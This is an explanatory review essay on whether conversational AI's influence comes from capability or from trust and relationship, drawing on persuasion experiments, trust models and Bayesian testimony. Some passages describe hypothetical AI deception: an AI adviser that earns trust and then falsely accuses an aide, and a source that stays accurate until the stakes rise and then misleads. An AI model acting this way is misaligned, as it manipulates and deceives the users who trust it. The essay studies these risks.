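# Does AI influence come from model capability or from relationship and trust?

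## The question and the terms it needs

Conversational AI systems are programs that hold a dialogue in ordinary language. Most run on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly. People use them to look things up, draft letters and get advice, and some use companion apps, which are chatbot services designed mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. These systems can change what their users believe and do, but it is much less clear where that influence comes from.

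Suppose a woman is thinking of leaving a secure job. One evening she tries a chatbot she has never used before, and for ten minutes it argues brilliantly that she should stay, citing labour-market figures and answering every objection within seconds. She also has an older, mediocre chatbot that has patchy knowledge and sometimes loses track of the conversation. But she has confided in it most evenings for a year, about her boss, her money and her divorce, and it advises her to go. Which chatbot influences her more?

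If capability matters more, influence goes to whoever has the best model. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, warn that if models grow more persuasive as they grow larger, the actors who control the largest ones gain an advantage over everybody else. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, add that even where both sides of a campaign can buy the same system, the company that builds it can decide which positions it will argue for. If relationship and trust matter more, influence goes to whoever has the users, and a firm with a mediocre model and a hundred million regular users may have more influence than a lab with an excellent model and few customers.

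The answer also affects what researchers should test. A ten-minute conversation between a paid volunteer and an unfamiliar chatbot is a fair test of the chatbot's influence as a stranger, but it barely tests its influence as a confidant. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own experiments, where persuaders and audience had never met. They note that any advantage an AI has over human strangers might not hold against a friend or a family doctor.

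### Capability

Capability is what a model can do in a conversation with a stranger: find facts, build arguments, adapt to what the other person writes, and reply fast. It includes both general ability and skill from training specifically for persuasion, and the two need to be distinguished.

General ability tends to rise with scale, meaning the model's size and the amount of computing used in its initial training. Post-training is later training that shapes how the model behaves, and developers can aim it at almost anything, including persuasion. To isolate scale, Hackenburg and colleagues gave open-source models of very different sizes the same post-training on 100,000 example conversations, so that size was the main remaining difference. They then tried two ways of training for persuasion directly. In the first, they trained the model to copy the past dialogues that had shifted people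 most. The second used a separate "reward model", trained on tens of thousands of conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's belief. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the user saw the one that the reward model scored highest.

The difference has political consequences. Very few organisations can afford to build the largest models, but persuasion training, if it works well enough, could make a small, free model that runs on a laptop effective at persuasion. So even if influence clearly comes from capability, it could still go to either a handful of companies or almost anybody.

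### Trust, credibility, familiarity and relationship

Trust is a user's willingness to rely on the AI, based on beliefs about its competence, goodwill and honesty. The idea comes from workplace research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) treated trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and proposed ability, benevolence and integrity as its grounds. They also distinguished trust from trustworthiness, since people can trust a source that does not deserve it. Mayer and Davis later stressed that trust is also distinct from its outcomes, the risks a person then takes. For a chatbot, the obvious outcome is advice uptake, meaning how far the user accepts or acts on a suggestion. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a paper on warmth and personal detail in chatbots, similarly separates persuasion, which it treats as a shift in attitude,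 from reliance, which is behaviour, and predicts that trust will matter for both.

Perceived credibility is how expert and honest a source seems to its audience, whether or not it is. A stranger can gain it immediately through a white coat or a confident tone. Trust also requires the user to be willing to lose something if their judgement of the source is wrong.

Familiarity is experience with a particular AI system gained through repeated use. It need not involve any closeness. Someone who has asked the same assistant for spreadsheet formulas for two years knows its habits well and may feel nothing for it. A relationship is a lasting bond as the user feels it, with closeness, attachment and expected future contact. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that the user's perception is what makes it one, and that whether the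 AI feels anything in return is largely beside the point. They borrow three marks of a close relationship from social psychology:

- interdependence: what each party does affects how things turn out for the other;
- irreplaceability: the bond would lose its character if someone swapped one of the parties for another;
- continuity: past exchanges shape later ones.

Frequent use does not supply these by itself. Kirk and colleagues point out that people in Britain spend almost five hours a day on their phones, yet the phone remains a channel to other people rather than a party to a relationship. A strong social response also does not require much capability. They retell the story of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist using simple rules. Its creator's secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew what it was, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave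 the room.

Personalisation, or adapting replies to what the system knows about a user, can involve both capability and relationship. A researcher can test the capability by pasting a stranger's age and politics into a chatbot's instructions. A system that remembers a year of conversations uses the same capability, but it also gives the user continuity, and perhaps a sense that no other chatbot could replace it.

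### Persuasion and manipulation

Influence, the widest term, means any change in a person's beliefs, attitudes, decisions or actions caused by contact with an AI system, whether or not anyone intended it. Persuasion is a deliberate attempt to change someone's view or behaviour through communication.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits their biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage their ability to decide for themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws much the same distinction but acknowledges that it is difficult to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Real conversations mix the two.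 In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, a fitness coach cites good medical evidence for exercise while also shaming the client's body.

Not everyone uses the words this way. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also includes deception, capturing attention and building relationships. Linch's usage suits a survey of everything that might go wrong, but it makes the present question hard to ask, because if winning a user's affection is a persuasive skill, relationship becomes part of capability and the two can't be compared.

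Influence can be manipulative or honest whether it comes from capability or from trust. A brilliant stranger can invent statistics, for example, while an old confidant can give honest reasons. El-Sayed and colleagues note that trust and rapport make people more receptive to good arguments and also easier to manipulate.

### Reach, weight and content

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses the political scientist John Zaller's two-step account of persuasion, in which a voter must first receive a message and then accept it. For AI, it helps to divide acceptance into how much weight the person gives the message because of its source and how far its content then moves them, which makes three steps in total.

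Reach is how many people encounter a persuasive message, and how often. Political campaigns spend heavily on it through advertising, phone banks and door-knocking. Simon calls a model's persuasiveness the easy part, since getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Capability helps a little with reach because people seek out useful tools, but even a very persuasive model can't influence people who don't use it. A relationship helps a great deal because the user comes back every evening without an advertisement. In ordinary use, though, their conversations are seldom about politics.

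Trust most directly affects the weight a listener gives a statement. The same sentence about a pension counts for more from an adviser the listener believes is competent and well-meaning, and formal models of credibility can be used to calculate how much more it should count. Capability also affects weight, because a fast, fluent, detailed answer looks like expertise. Even a stranger can come to seem credible within one conversation.

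Capability matters most for the content of what a model says, including its facts, arguments and replies to objections. Trust can still affect how well that content persuades. A user who has confided in a chatbot for a year has told it what she fears and which arguments she has already rejected, and a weaker model with that knowledge may find the right point sooner than a stronger one without it. She may also check less of what the chatbot tells her.

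Capability and trust overlap as explanations of AI influence, mainly because good performance earns trust. Ability is one of the three grounds for trust that Mayer and colleagues proposed. Lee and See's model of trust in automation, which *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) applies to AI sales, also lists performance as a basis of trust, along with process and purpose.

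*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, a 2026 essay on the web forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a story. A politician ignores an AI adviser's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state pays $40 million for emergency repairs, so the politician learns to listen. Later the same AI falsely claims that a longtime human aide is disloyal, and the politician has good reason to believe it. The essay's author says in the comments that the AI may not need to be that good at persuasion, because much of its influence comes from trust it has earned through visible success. One commenter agrees that powerful systems would tempt people to defer to them, but argues that deferring to an adviser because it is competent is not persuasion.

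The commenter has a point about the word, but the case still counts as influence, and it shows capability working through trust. Trust and capability can still vary separately. Trust builds up from past performance and capability is what the model can do today, so a company could put a weaker model behind a familiar name and keep the trust, at least for a while. Trust can also grow from things that have little to do with being right. El-Sayed and colleagues include politeness, flattery and a readiness to agree among the features they list under trust and rapport. To learn how much trust and capability each contribute to influence, a study has to change one and hold the other constant.

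### How researchers measure an effect

Most of the evidence on capability comes from single-conversation experiments, which measure people's views before and after one assigned conversation with an unfamiliar AI. Their strength is that they randomly assign people to the persuasive chatbot or a control group, so in a large sample the groups start out alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else. If the groups' views then differ by more than chance would produce, the conversation caused the difference.

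Control groups vary between studies. Chen and colleagues showed their control group a video on an unrelated subject. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had theirs chat with an AI about a neutral topic, which also removes any effect of simply talking to a chatbot from the comparison.

Suppose 1,000 people rate their support for a rent cap from 0 to 100, and the average is 50. Half of them, picked at random, talk to a chatbot that argues for the cap. The rest talk to one about gardening. Afterwards, the first group averages 56 and the gardening group averages 51. The effect is 5 percentage points, not 6, because the gardening group rose by a point without hearing any argument. This average effect could mean that everyone moved 5 points, or that one person in ten moved 50 and the others didn't move.

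Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out a group's answers are. If ratings of the rent cap have an SD of 25 points, the 5-point effect is 5 divided by 25, or 0.2 SD. On a five-point scale with an SD of 1.2, an effect of 0.2 SD would be 0.24 points.

"Percentage point" can mean a point on a 0–100 scale, as with the rent cap. When researchers sort answers into support and no support, as Chen and colleagues also do, it means one more supporter in every hundred people. A claim that one chatbot is "50% more persuasive" than another compares the sizes of their effects, such as 7.5 points against 5.

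All of these results come from people whom researchers paid to have the conversation, so the numbers don't measure how many people a chatbot would reach outside a study. If a campaign could get only one voter in a hundred to talk to its chatbot, a 5-point effect would move the electorate by a twentieth of a point.

People's survey answers also don't always match their behaviour, so some experiments measure behaviour directly, such as how much of a £1 bonus participants give to charity after the conversation, or whether they follow an AI's advice over an expert's. A weaker method is to ask raters how persuasive a message seems. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for relying on such ratings in a risk assessment, because raters can find a message persuasive even if it changes nobody's mind.

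Random assignment suits the study of capability far better than the study of relationships, because researchers can assign people to a chatbot but can't make them confide in it for a year. The closest substitute is a longitudinal study, which measures the same people several times over days, weeks or months and can randomly assign them to use a system regularly in between. Otherwise, researchers have to observe people who formed the bond on their own. These people may have chosen and kept their chatbot because they already found it convincing, so a strong link between closeness and influence could mean that closeness increases influence or that influence increases closeness.

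## Theories of how the message and its source combine

Psychologists and philosophers studied how a message combines with its source long before chatbots existed, and they disagree about how it happens. Trust in a speaker might add to the effect of the arguments. It might replace them, so that a trusted speaker hardly needs good ones. Or it might multiply their effect, so that good arguments persuade strongly when they come from a trusted speaker and barely at all from a distrusted one. If trust replaces arguments, a mediocre chatbot that a user has long trusted would lose little influence to a far more capable rival. If trust multiplies their effect, a chatbot with both trust and good arguments would be far more influential than a chatbot with only one of them.

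### When people weigh arguments and when they lean on the source

By the 1970s, persuasion research had produced many contradictory results. An expert speaker sometimes persuaded people more, sometimes persuaded them less and sometimes made no difference. Petty and Cacioppo (1986) argued in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* that the results depended on how hard the audience was thinking. They used "elaboration" to mean examining the arguments in a message and relating them to what one already knows. It ranges from no thought at all to scrutiny of every argument.

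How much people elaborate on a message depends on their motivation and ability. They are more motivated when the topic affects them personally, and less able when they are distracted or know little about the subject. A person with enough motivation and ability takes the "central route", and her attitude changes if the arguments prompt more favourable thoughts than she had before. Without enough of either, she takes the "peripheral route" and relies on a cue, such as the speaker's expertise or likeability. In Petty and Cacioppo's example, the US Treasury Secretary proposes a tax reform. One citizen consults tax lawyers and recalculates his own taxes under the new rules, while another relies on how credible the Secretary seems.

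Petty and Cacioppo note that a highly motivated person who lacks the ability to judge a message may have to rely on the credibility of its source. For example, a patient with a worrying scan result may read a chatbot's explanation carefully but lack the medical knowledge to judge it.

In this model, people rely more on cues when they scrutinise a message less. Attitudes that change through the central route last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better than those that change through the peripheral route. Peripheral changes tend to fade unless the cue is renewed, which is why advertisers and campaigns repeat themselves. Daily use of a chatbot renews the cue without extra effort, and many everyday requests involve little scrutiny. In *Persuasion at First Sight?*, a study of a recipe assistant, Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2024) assumed that people casually looking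 for something to cook would take the peripheral route and treat their trust in the assistant as a cue.

Capability and trust correspond poorly to the central and peripheral routes, respectively. Petty and Cacioppo describe a cigarette advertisement that lists twenty reasons to buy the brand. Older smokers might weigh the reasons, while teenage non-smokers might be briefly impressed by the number of them. A long AI reply full of facts could persuade a careless reader in the same way, without her weighing any of the facts.

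The source can also change how hard people think about a message. Priester and Petty (1995), in *Source Attributions and Persuasion*, predicted that people who try to save mental effort would not scrutinise a message if they could assume the speaker was truthful. Earlier studies had suggested that a speaker who takes an unexpected position seems more trustworthy, so listeners examine the message less. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002), in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, concluded that an unexpected position reduces scrutiny only when it goes against the speaker's own interests.

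When people scrutinize an argument less, they are less likely to notice its flaws or its strengths. If trust makes people less careful, it should help a chatbot with mediocre arguments more than one with excellent arguments.

Some psychologists reject the two routes, and Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) proposed a single one. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) summarises their view as one in which people treat arguments and cues as the same kind of thing and reason from both. Someone thinking very hard might then decide that a source's track record is the best evidence she has, which is harder to explain with the two-route model.

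### Grounds for trust, and reasons to be wary

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman distinguish three grounds for trust that a word like "credible" combines: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular area, so a manager may trust a colleague with the accounts but not with a difficult client. Benevolence is goodwill towards the person who trusts, beyond self-interest. Integrity is keeping to principles that the person who trusts accepts, such as honesty. Ischen and colleagues apply the same three beliefs to virtual assistants. They say users judge ability from performance, and benevolence and integrity from whether the assistant seems to share their values and motives.

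Daily use gives a user much better evidence of an assistant's ability than of its goodwill or honesty. She soon finds out whether a recipe works or a spreadsheet formula runs, but she learns very little about what the company behind the assistant wants. The assistant's kind manner is weak evidence of goodwill because the company chose it. This model of trust also implies that trust should transfer unevenly between subjects. Being good at recipes is no reason to believe an assistant about pensions, but a belief that it is honest and on her side would apply to both. If months of help with spreadsheets make a chatbot more influential about politics, that is probably because of what users believe about its motives, unless they assume that a chatbot good at spreadsheets also knows about politics.

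Ischen and colleagues also expected more conversations to raise trust and more trust to bring people back. Capability could start this loop, but a model that is merely good enough might keep it going.

Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model, from 1994, describes how people defend themselves against persuasion. People learn over their lives how persuaders operate, and they use this alongside what they know about the topic and the persuader. A shopper who recognises a salesman's compliment as a sales tactic discounts it. The model also covers what the persuader knows about the target. Vonschallen and colleagues point out that the model assumes human persuaders, and they extend this part to what a chatbot has stored or can look up about its user.

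For a chatbot in daily use, the model suggests why users might miss an attempt at persuasion and also why they might notice one. Someone who opens the chatbot for help does not expect a sales pitch, and Ischen and colleagues argue that users who trust an assistant will be less critical in judging whether it is trying to persuade them. But a regular user also knows how the assistant usually behaves, so she is the person most likely to notice if it starts recommending a particular lemonade after a year without mentioning any brands.

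Reeves and Nass claimed in 1996 that people treat computers as social beings. The psychologist B. J. Fogg applied a similar idea to persuasion. As Vonschallen and colleagues describe his account, a program that shows signs of personality or emotion, or takes on a social role, triggers automatic social responses and can then persuade people through praise, similarity and the urge to return a favour, much as a person would. The secretary who wanted privacy with ELIZA fits this account well.

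If Reeves and Nass are right, a chatbot should have some social influence from its first message, before any relationship exists. Daily use would add opportunities for influence, since a user who has had a year of patient help may feel obliged to consider what the chatbot says. But they claim only that people respond socially, which leaves open whether the response grows stronger with repeated use or weakens as the novelty wears off.

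### A Bayesian account of testimony

Unlike these theories, Bayesian probability, a set of rules for revising beliefs in light of evidence, gives a number for how much a trusted source's word should count. It measures the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false multiplies the odds that the claim is true by ten.

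*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) models evidence from an instrument that may not work. A reliable instrument always reports the facts, while an unreliable one gives a positive report with the same probability whatever the facts are. Suppose a hypothesis has an even chance of being true, and the result it predicts occurs three times in four if it is true and one time in four if it is false. A positive report from an instrument known to work raises belief in the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.75. If the instrument has only an even chance of working, and a broken one gives positive reports half the time, belief rises to 0.625.

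Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, applied this reasoning to arguments between people. They derived that the strength of the message and the reliability of the source multiply. Students' ratings of short dialogues broadly matched this prediction, and were especially high when strong evidence came from a reliable source.

The numbers in this example are invented. The woman thinks there is a 0.30 probability that her industry will cut jobs next year. A chatbot tells her about a survey of employers that points to cuts. She believes the survey is genuine with probability r, and a genuine survey of this kind favours the claim that cuts are coming by m to 1. If the survey is not genuine, the chatbot made it up, and would have done so whether or not cuts were coming.

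If cuts are coming, set the probability that she hears about such a survey at 1, whether it is genuine or invented. If they are not coming, a genuine survey turns up with probability 1/m, but an invented one still turns up every time. The total is then r/m + (1 − r), and dividing 1 by this gives the weight of the evidence:

weight = 1 / (r/m + 1 − r)

A probability of 0.30 means odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying those odds by the weight and converting back gives her new belief.

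| Probability that the survey is genuine (r) | Belief if m = 10 | Belief if m = 100 | Highest possible belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.343 | 0.348 | 0.349 |
| 0.8 | 0.605 | 0.673 | 0.682 |

Making the evidence ten times as strong shifts her belief by only half a percentage point when she distrusts the chatbot, and by almost seven points when she trusts it. Raising r from 0.2 to 0.8 while keeping the weaker evidence shifts her belief by 26 points.

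The weight levels off because of the term 1 − r, the chance that the survey is invented. As m grows, r/m shrinks towards zero but 1 − r stays the same, so the weight can never exceed 1/(1 − r), which is 1.25 at the lower level of trust and 5 at the higher one. When a user cannot check a claim, trust therefore limits how far better evidence can raise the weight. Hahn and colleagues plot the same levelling-off for a source with a 0.6 probability of being reliable, using evidence that runs up to about ten trillion to 1.

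The r in this formula combines the grounds for trust that Mayer and colleagues treated separately. If the woman is certain that the chatbot knows the answer but thinks there is only an even chance that it is honest, r is 0.5 and the cap is 2. A more capable model can't raise the cap unless its capability also makes it seem more honest.

The exact cap depends on the assumption that a chatbot that invents evidence always invents it in support of the claim. This is Bovens and Hartmann's formula with an unreliable instrument that always gives a positive report. If an inventing chatbot would have supported the claim only half the time, its support is more informative, and at r = 0.8 the cap rises from 5 to 9. A user with persuasion knowledge, who realises that the chatbot's job is to sell her something, will assume it would have found support regardless of the facts, which brings the cap back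 down to 5.

When a chatbot offers many facts, their combined effect depends on how the user thinks it goes wrong. Suppose it offers ten, each with r = 0.2 and m = 10. If she thinks each fact is separately genuine or invented, the weights multiply and her belief rises from 0.30 to 0.757. If she thinks the chatbot is either honest throughout or making everything up, the ten facts act like one very strong fact and her belief rises only to 0.349. A long list should therefore persuade people who think a chatbot's errors are random far more than it persuades people who suspect a motive.

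Trust can also change during the conversation. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, stress that people's view of a source affects how far they believe its message, and that the message also affects their view of the source. Even a trusted source loses some trust when it says something surprising. In the illustration with r = 0.8 and m = 10, hearing about the survey lowers the woman's estimate that it is genuine from 0.80 to about 0.60, because the survey supports a claim she thought unlikely.

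### Claims a user can check

The cap applies only when the user has to take the chatbot's word for something. If the woman finds the survey on the website of the national statistics office, her belief that it is genuine no longer depends on her opinion of the chatbot. For that survey r becomes 1, so the 1 − r term drops out and the weight is simply m. Starting from 0.30 again, her belief rises to 0.811 when m is 10 and 0.977 when m is 100, and stronger evidence could bring it arbitrarily close to 1. The same goes for reasoning she can follow herself, such as a calculation of what a loan will cost. When she can check a claim in these ways, a capable chatbot she has never used before can be as convincing as one she has trusted for years.

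Most checks are imperfect. Suppose a one-minute search would expose nine out of ten invented surveys and never reject a genuine one. At r = 0.2, passing this check substantially raises a survey's cap, from 1.25 to 3.5, but does not remove it.

All this assumes that the user checks the chatbot's claims. If people skip scrutiny when they think a speaker is truthful, the users who trust their chatbots most will open the fewest links. Trust would then raise the limit on how much an unchecked claim can influence them and also increase the number of claims that go unchecked. *Personalized to Persuade* draws a compatible prediction from Lee and See's work on automation, that trust will guide reliance most when users can't fully understand a system, as when they know little about the task. People often ask chatbots about subjects they know little about.

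### A source that earns trust in order to use it

So far, the user has estimated r from a record that the source did not deliberately shape. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) considers sources that build their record deliberately. In its models, one party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and only the other's actions can show that it is reliable. The other party becomes credible by being consistently accurate and useful. Both honest sources and those with hidden aims have reason to build credibility this way, because a source with hidden aims can sometimes benefit from exploiting the trust it has earned.

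Suppose a dishonest adviser would gain 1 from a lie about something small and 50 from a lie about the client's life savings. The client discovers any lie soon afterwards and leaves for good. The adviser can therefore lie only once, so it behaves exactly like an honest adviser until the savings come up. It would tell a small lie instead only if the savings had less than about a one-in-fifty chance of ever coming up.

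The client's record of correct answers is good evidence of her adviser's ability but almost no evidence of integrity, because a dishonest adviser waiting for her savings would also answer correctly. If dishonest advisers instead answered at random and were right half the time, each correct answer would double the odds that hers was honest, and five in a row would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.97. A client who understands this should become more careful when the stakes jump, which makes the dishonest adviser's strategy less profitable.

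People can protect themselves to some extent by starting with small matters. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses repeated advice in which one party controls the stakes, and finds that the stakes rise over time when the potential conflict of interest is large. Many people treat a new assistant similarly, asking about recipes before they ask about medical symptoms. This exposes a source that misleads them for small gains, but not one that waits until the stakes are higher.

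Sobel's argument applies even if the chatbot has no hidden aim of its own, because the company that runs it can have one, and may develop it only later. A company could run an honest assistant for three years and then sell placement in its answers about mortgages, while users still trust it because of the earlier version. The threat of losing its reputation restrains the company only if users eventually find out, so it doesn't deter lying when nobody ever checks the advice.

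### Predictions that experiments can test

The theories disagree most sharply about how trust changes the effect of argument quality. On the Bayesian account, trust should widen the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak evidence when people can see how strong the evidence would be if true but can't verify it. If trust mainly makes people careless, it should narrow that gap. A single-conversation experiment could test this by varying whether a chatbot gives strong or weak arguments and whether it is presented as trustworthy or untrustworthy. Letting half the participants check the evidence would also test whether distrust caps the effect of evidence people can't verify. If it does, being able to check should make argument quality matter much more to people who distrust the chatbot. Telling some participants that the chatbot has been instructed to persuade them would test the effect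 of persuasion knowledge.

Researchers need longitudinal studies to test predictions about change over time. They can measure whether repeated use raises trust, whether people whose trust rises later become easier to persuade, and whether trust earned on one subject carries over to another. They can also measure attitudes again weeks after the last conversation to see which changes have faded.

Testing Sobel's prediction about users would require an assistant that gives correct advice for days and then bad advice when more money is at stake. The result would show whether people become more careful as the stakes rise, but not whether a company would exploit them if they didn't, because that depends on what the company stands to gain and how likely its users are to find out.

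## Experiments on trusted and distrusted human sources

Researchers can find out what trust adds to a message by attributing the same words to different sources. Because the content stays fixed, any difference in persuasion must come from what readers think of the source. Psychologists were running such experiments with newspapers, scientists and columnists long before chatbots existed.

### The same article under two names

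Hovland and Weiss (1951) reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They wrote articles on four questions: whether antihistamines should stay on sale without a prescription, whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine, whether the steel industry was to blame for a steel shortage, and whether television would reduce the number of cinemas. Each article had a version for and a version against, using essentially the same facts, and either version could be attributed to a trusted or a distrusted source. The submarine article was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the participants rated trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% rated trustworthy.

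Students on a history course at Yale filled in what looked like an unrelated national opinion survey. Five days later a guest lecturer, who was really one of the experimenters, asked them to read four articles, two from trusted sources and two from distrusted ones. Right after reading, they answered questions about their opinions and took a quiz on the facts. They did both again four weeks later, without warning. Sixty-one students attended all three sessions, which gave 244 readings to analyse.

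Net opinion change here is the percentage of readings after which a student's opinion moved towards the article, minus the percentage after which it moved away.

| | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Net opinion change, straight after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Net opinion change, four weeks after reading | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| Quiz answers correct, straight after reading | 84.0% | 81.5% |
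| Quiz answers correct, four weeks after reading | 64.5% | 66.7% |

At first, the trusted sources changed students' opinions more than three times as often as the distrusted ones. Students learned the facts equally well from both, so distrust seems to have kept them from accepting what they read, not from learning it. They also judged the reasoning less favorably when they distrusted the source. Among students who had disagreed with an article's position or had no view, 50% thought the facts justified its conclusion when the source was trusted and 37% when it was not. Users' opinions of a chatbot's arguments may likewise depend partly on their opinion of the chatbot, which would make it harder to separate the effects of capability and trust by asking them.

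The results for single topics suggest that an obvious political motive may weaken a source's influence more than a lack of expertise does. Two of the distrusted sources, Pravda and an anti-labour newspaper columnist who wrote about steel, had such a motive, and their net effects were 0% and −4%. The other two, a popular picture magazine writing about drugs and a film-gossip columnist writing about cinemas, mainly lacked expertise, and their net effects were 13% and 17%. The gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune*. This fits the Bayesian point that a source which would make a claim whether or not it was true gives little evidence for it. But each figure comes from about thirty readings, and the topics also differed in other ways.

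Hovland and Weiss also acknowledged that they had no neutral comparison. The 16-point gap could mean that trust made the articles more persuasive, that distrust made them less so, or both.

### The sleeper effect

After four weeks the gap had disappeared. Hovland had seen something similar during the Second World War, when an army propaganda film changed soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. He and his colleagues called this delayed rise in persuasion the sleeper effect, and suggested that people remember a claim after they have forgotten their reason to doubt it. But of the Yale students who had not shared a distrusted source's position beforehand, 55% could still name the source four weeks later. Hovland and Weiss concluded that for the effect to occur, people need only stop connecting the claim with its source.

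Later researchers struggled to reproduce the effect, and *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) called it notoriously difficult to obtain. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled 72 data sets in a meta-analysis. On average, people who had a reason to discount a message agreed with it slightly more over time, by 0.08 standard deviations. But people who had never read the message shifted by the same amount, so the rise was not evidence of delayed persuasion. People who had read a message from a trusted source agreed with it less over time, by 0.21 standard deviations. On average, then, the gap between trusted and discounted messages narrows mostly because the trusted source loses its advantage.

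Kumkale and Albarracín found a sleeper effect of about 0.25 SD, but only when the reason for doubt came after the message and readers were motivated and able to think about its content. That order gives the message time to persuade readers before they learn that they should discount it. Notes saying that a message was wrong produced a delayed rise in persuasion of 0.22 SD, whereas attributing the message to an untrustworthy source produced almost none (0.02 SD).

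A chatbot that a user distrusts from the start is therefore unlikely to persuade her weeks later. Delayed persuasion is more likely when a user reads a chatbot's careful argument for a particular mortgage, finds it convincing, and only then learns that the lender paid for the recommendation. She may reject the advice that day but gradually return to it as she forgets about the payment. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of warnings on false news stories, raises the same worry about "disputed" tags, since a reader may see the story again without the tag.

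Reminders can also bring a source's effect back. In a 1953 experiment by Kelman and Hovland, trusted sources at first had an advantage of 0.35 SD over distrusted ones. Three weeks later, the advantage was 0.02 SD among people who received no reminder of the source and 0.75 SD among people whom the experimenters reminded. These figures are very imprecise, with fewer than a hundred people in each group. They still matter for chatbots in daily use, because a user who returns to the same chatbot to discuss the same decision is reminded of the source every time, unlike someone who used it only once.

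### How much credibility matters, and to whom

*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004) reviewed five decades of this research. In studies that varied only credibility, the more credible source was generally more persuasive. In studies that also varied something else, such as the message or the audience, the more credible source was less persuasive under some conditions, possibly because readers pay less attention to good arguments from a source they trust.

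*The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 53 studies with about 4,500 participants. Immediately after the message, credible sources were more persuasive than non-credible ones by 0.35 or 0.42 SD, depending on the statistical method. About two weeks later, the difference was 0.21 or 0.23 SD. On the rent-cap scale used earlier, where one SD is 25 points, 0.35 SD is almost 9 points. The analysis included only studies that succeeded in making one source seem more credible, so these figures are for differences in credibility that people noticed.

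The advantage varied greatly with what people already thought and knew:

| Audience | Advantage of credible source at once (SD) | About two weeks later (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| No existing view, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No existing view, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Existing view, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Existing view, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Experiments on AI persuasion often use political questions, on which most people already have a view. The table suggests that a source's credibility will matter less on these questions than on questions about an unfamiliar drug or pension scheme. A credible source's advantage also fades fastest among people with no view and little knowledge, but that does little to protect someone who signs a pension form the same afternoon.

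The studies provide little evidence on whether trust multiplies the effect of good arguments or replaces them. Kumkale and colleagues wanted to compare strong with weak arguments, but few of the original experiments had varied argument strength. Decades of research on credibility therefore show that the source matters when the content is the same, but not how much better the content would have to be to make up for a distrusted source.

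Distrusted messages still had some effect. In the 2004 meta-analysis, people who had reason to discount a message agreed with it 0.19 SD more than people who had not read it, though Crano and Riffat, in *The Demise of Trust*, describe Hovland's research group as treating trust in a source as a "sine qua non" of persuasion.

That meta-analysis also includes a neutral comparison, which Hovland and Weiss lacked. Messages from credible sources were no more persuasive than similar messages with no source. Kumkale and Albarracín presume that readers considered unnamed sources credible. If so, the credibility effect in these experiments arises mostly because distrust makes messages less persuasive, and extra credentials add little when people already believe a source by default.

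This weighs against the view that relationships give a chatbot most of its influence. An excellent chatbot may have almost as much influence on a new user as on one who knows it, provided nothing makes the new user suspicious. But readers in a university experiment have some reason to assume that the material is sound, and paid volunteers in a chatbot experiment may assume the same. People who come across an unknown chatbot in an advertisement may not, so a familiar name could add more influence outside the laboratory than in it.

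### Bonds with people on a screen

The nearest precedent for closeness, as opposed to credibility, comes from broadcasting. In 1956, Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl described how radio and television performers talk to an audience as if in private conversation, so that people come to feel they know a performer who has never heard of them. They called this para-social interaction. Researchers now usually use "parasocial interaction" for the sense of contact during a programme and "parasocial relationship" for a bond that continues after it ends. *How Parasocial Relationships Affect Our Self-Concepts* (Gabriel, Young and colleagues, 2023) defines these relationships as one-sided and includes bonds with fictional characters as well as celebrities.

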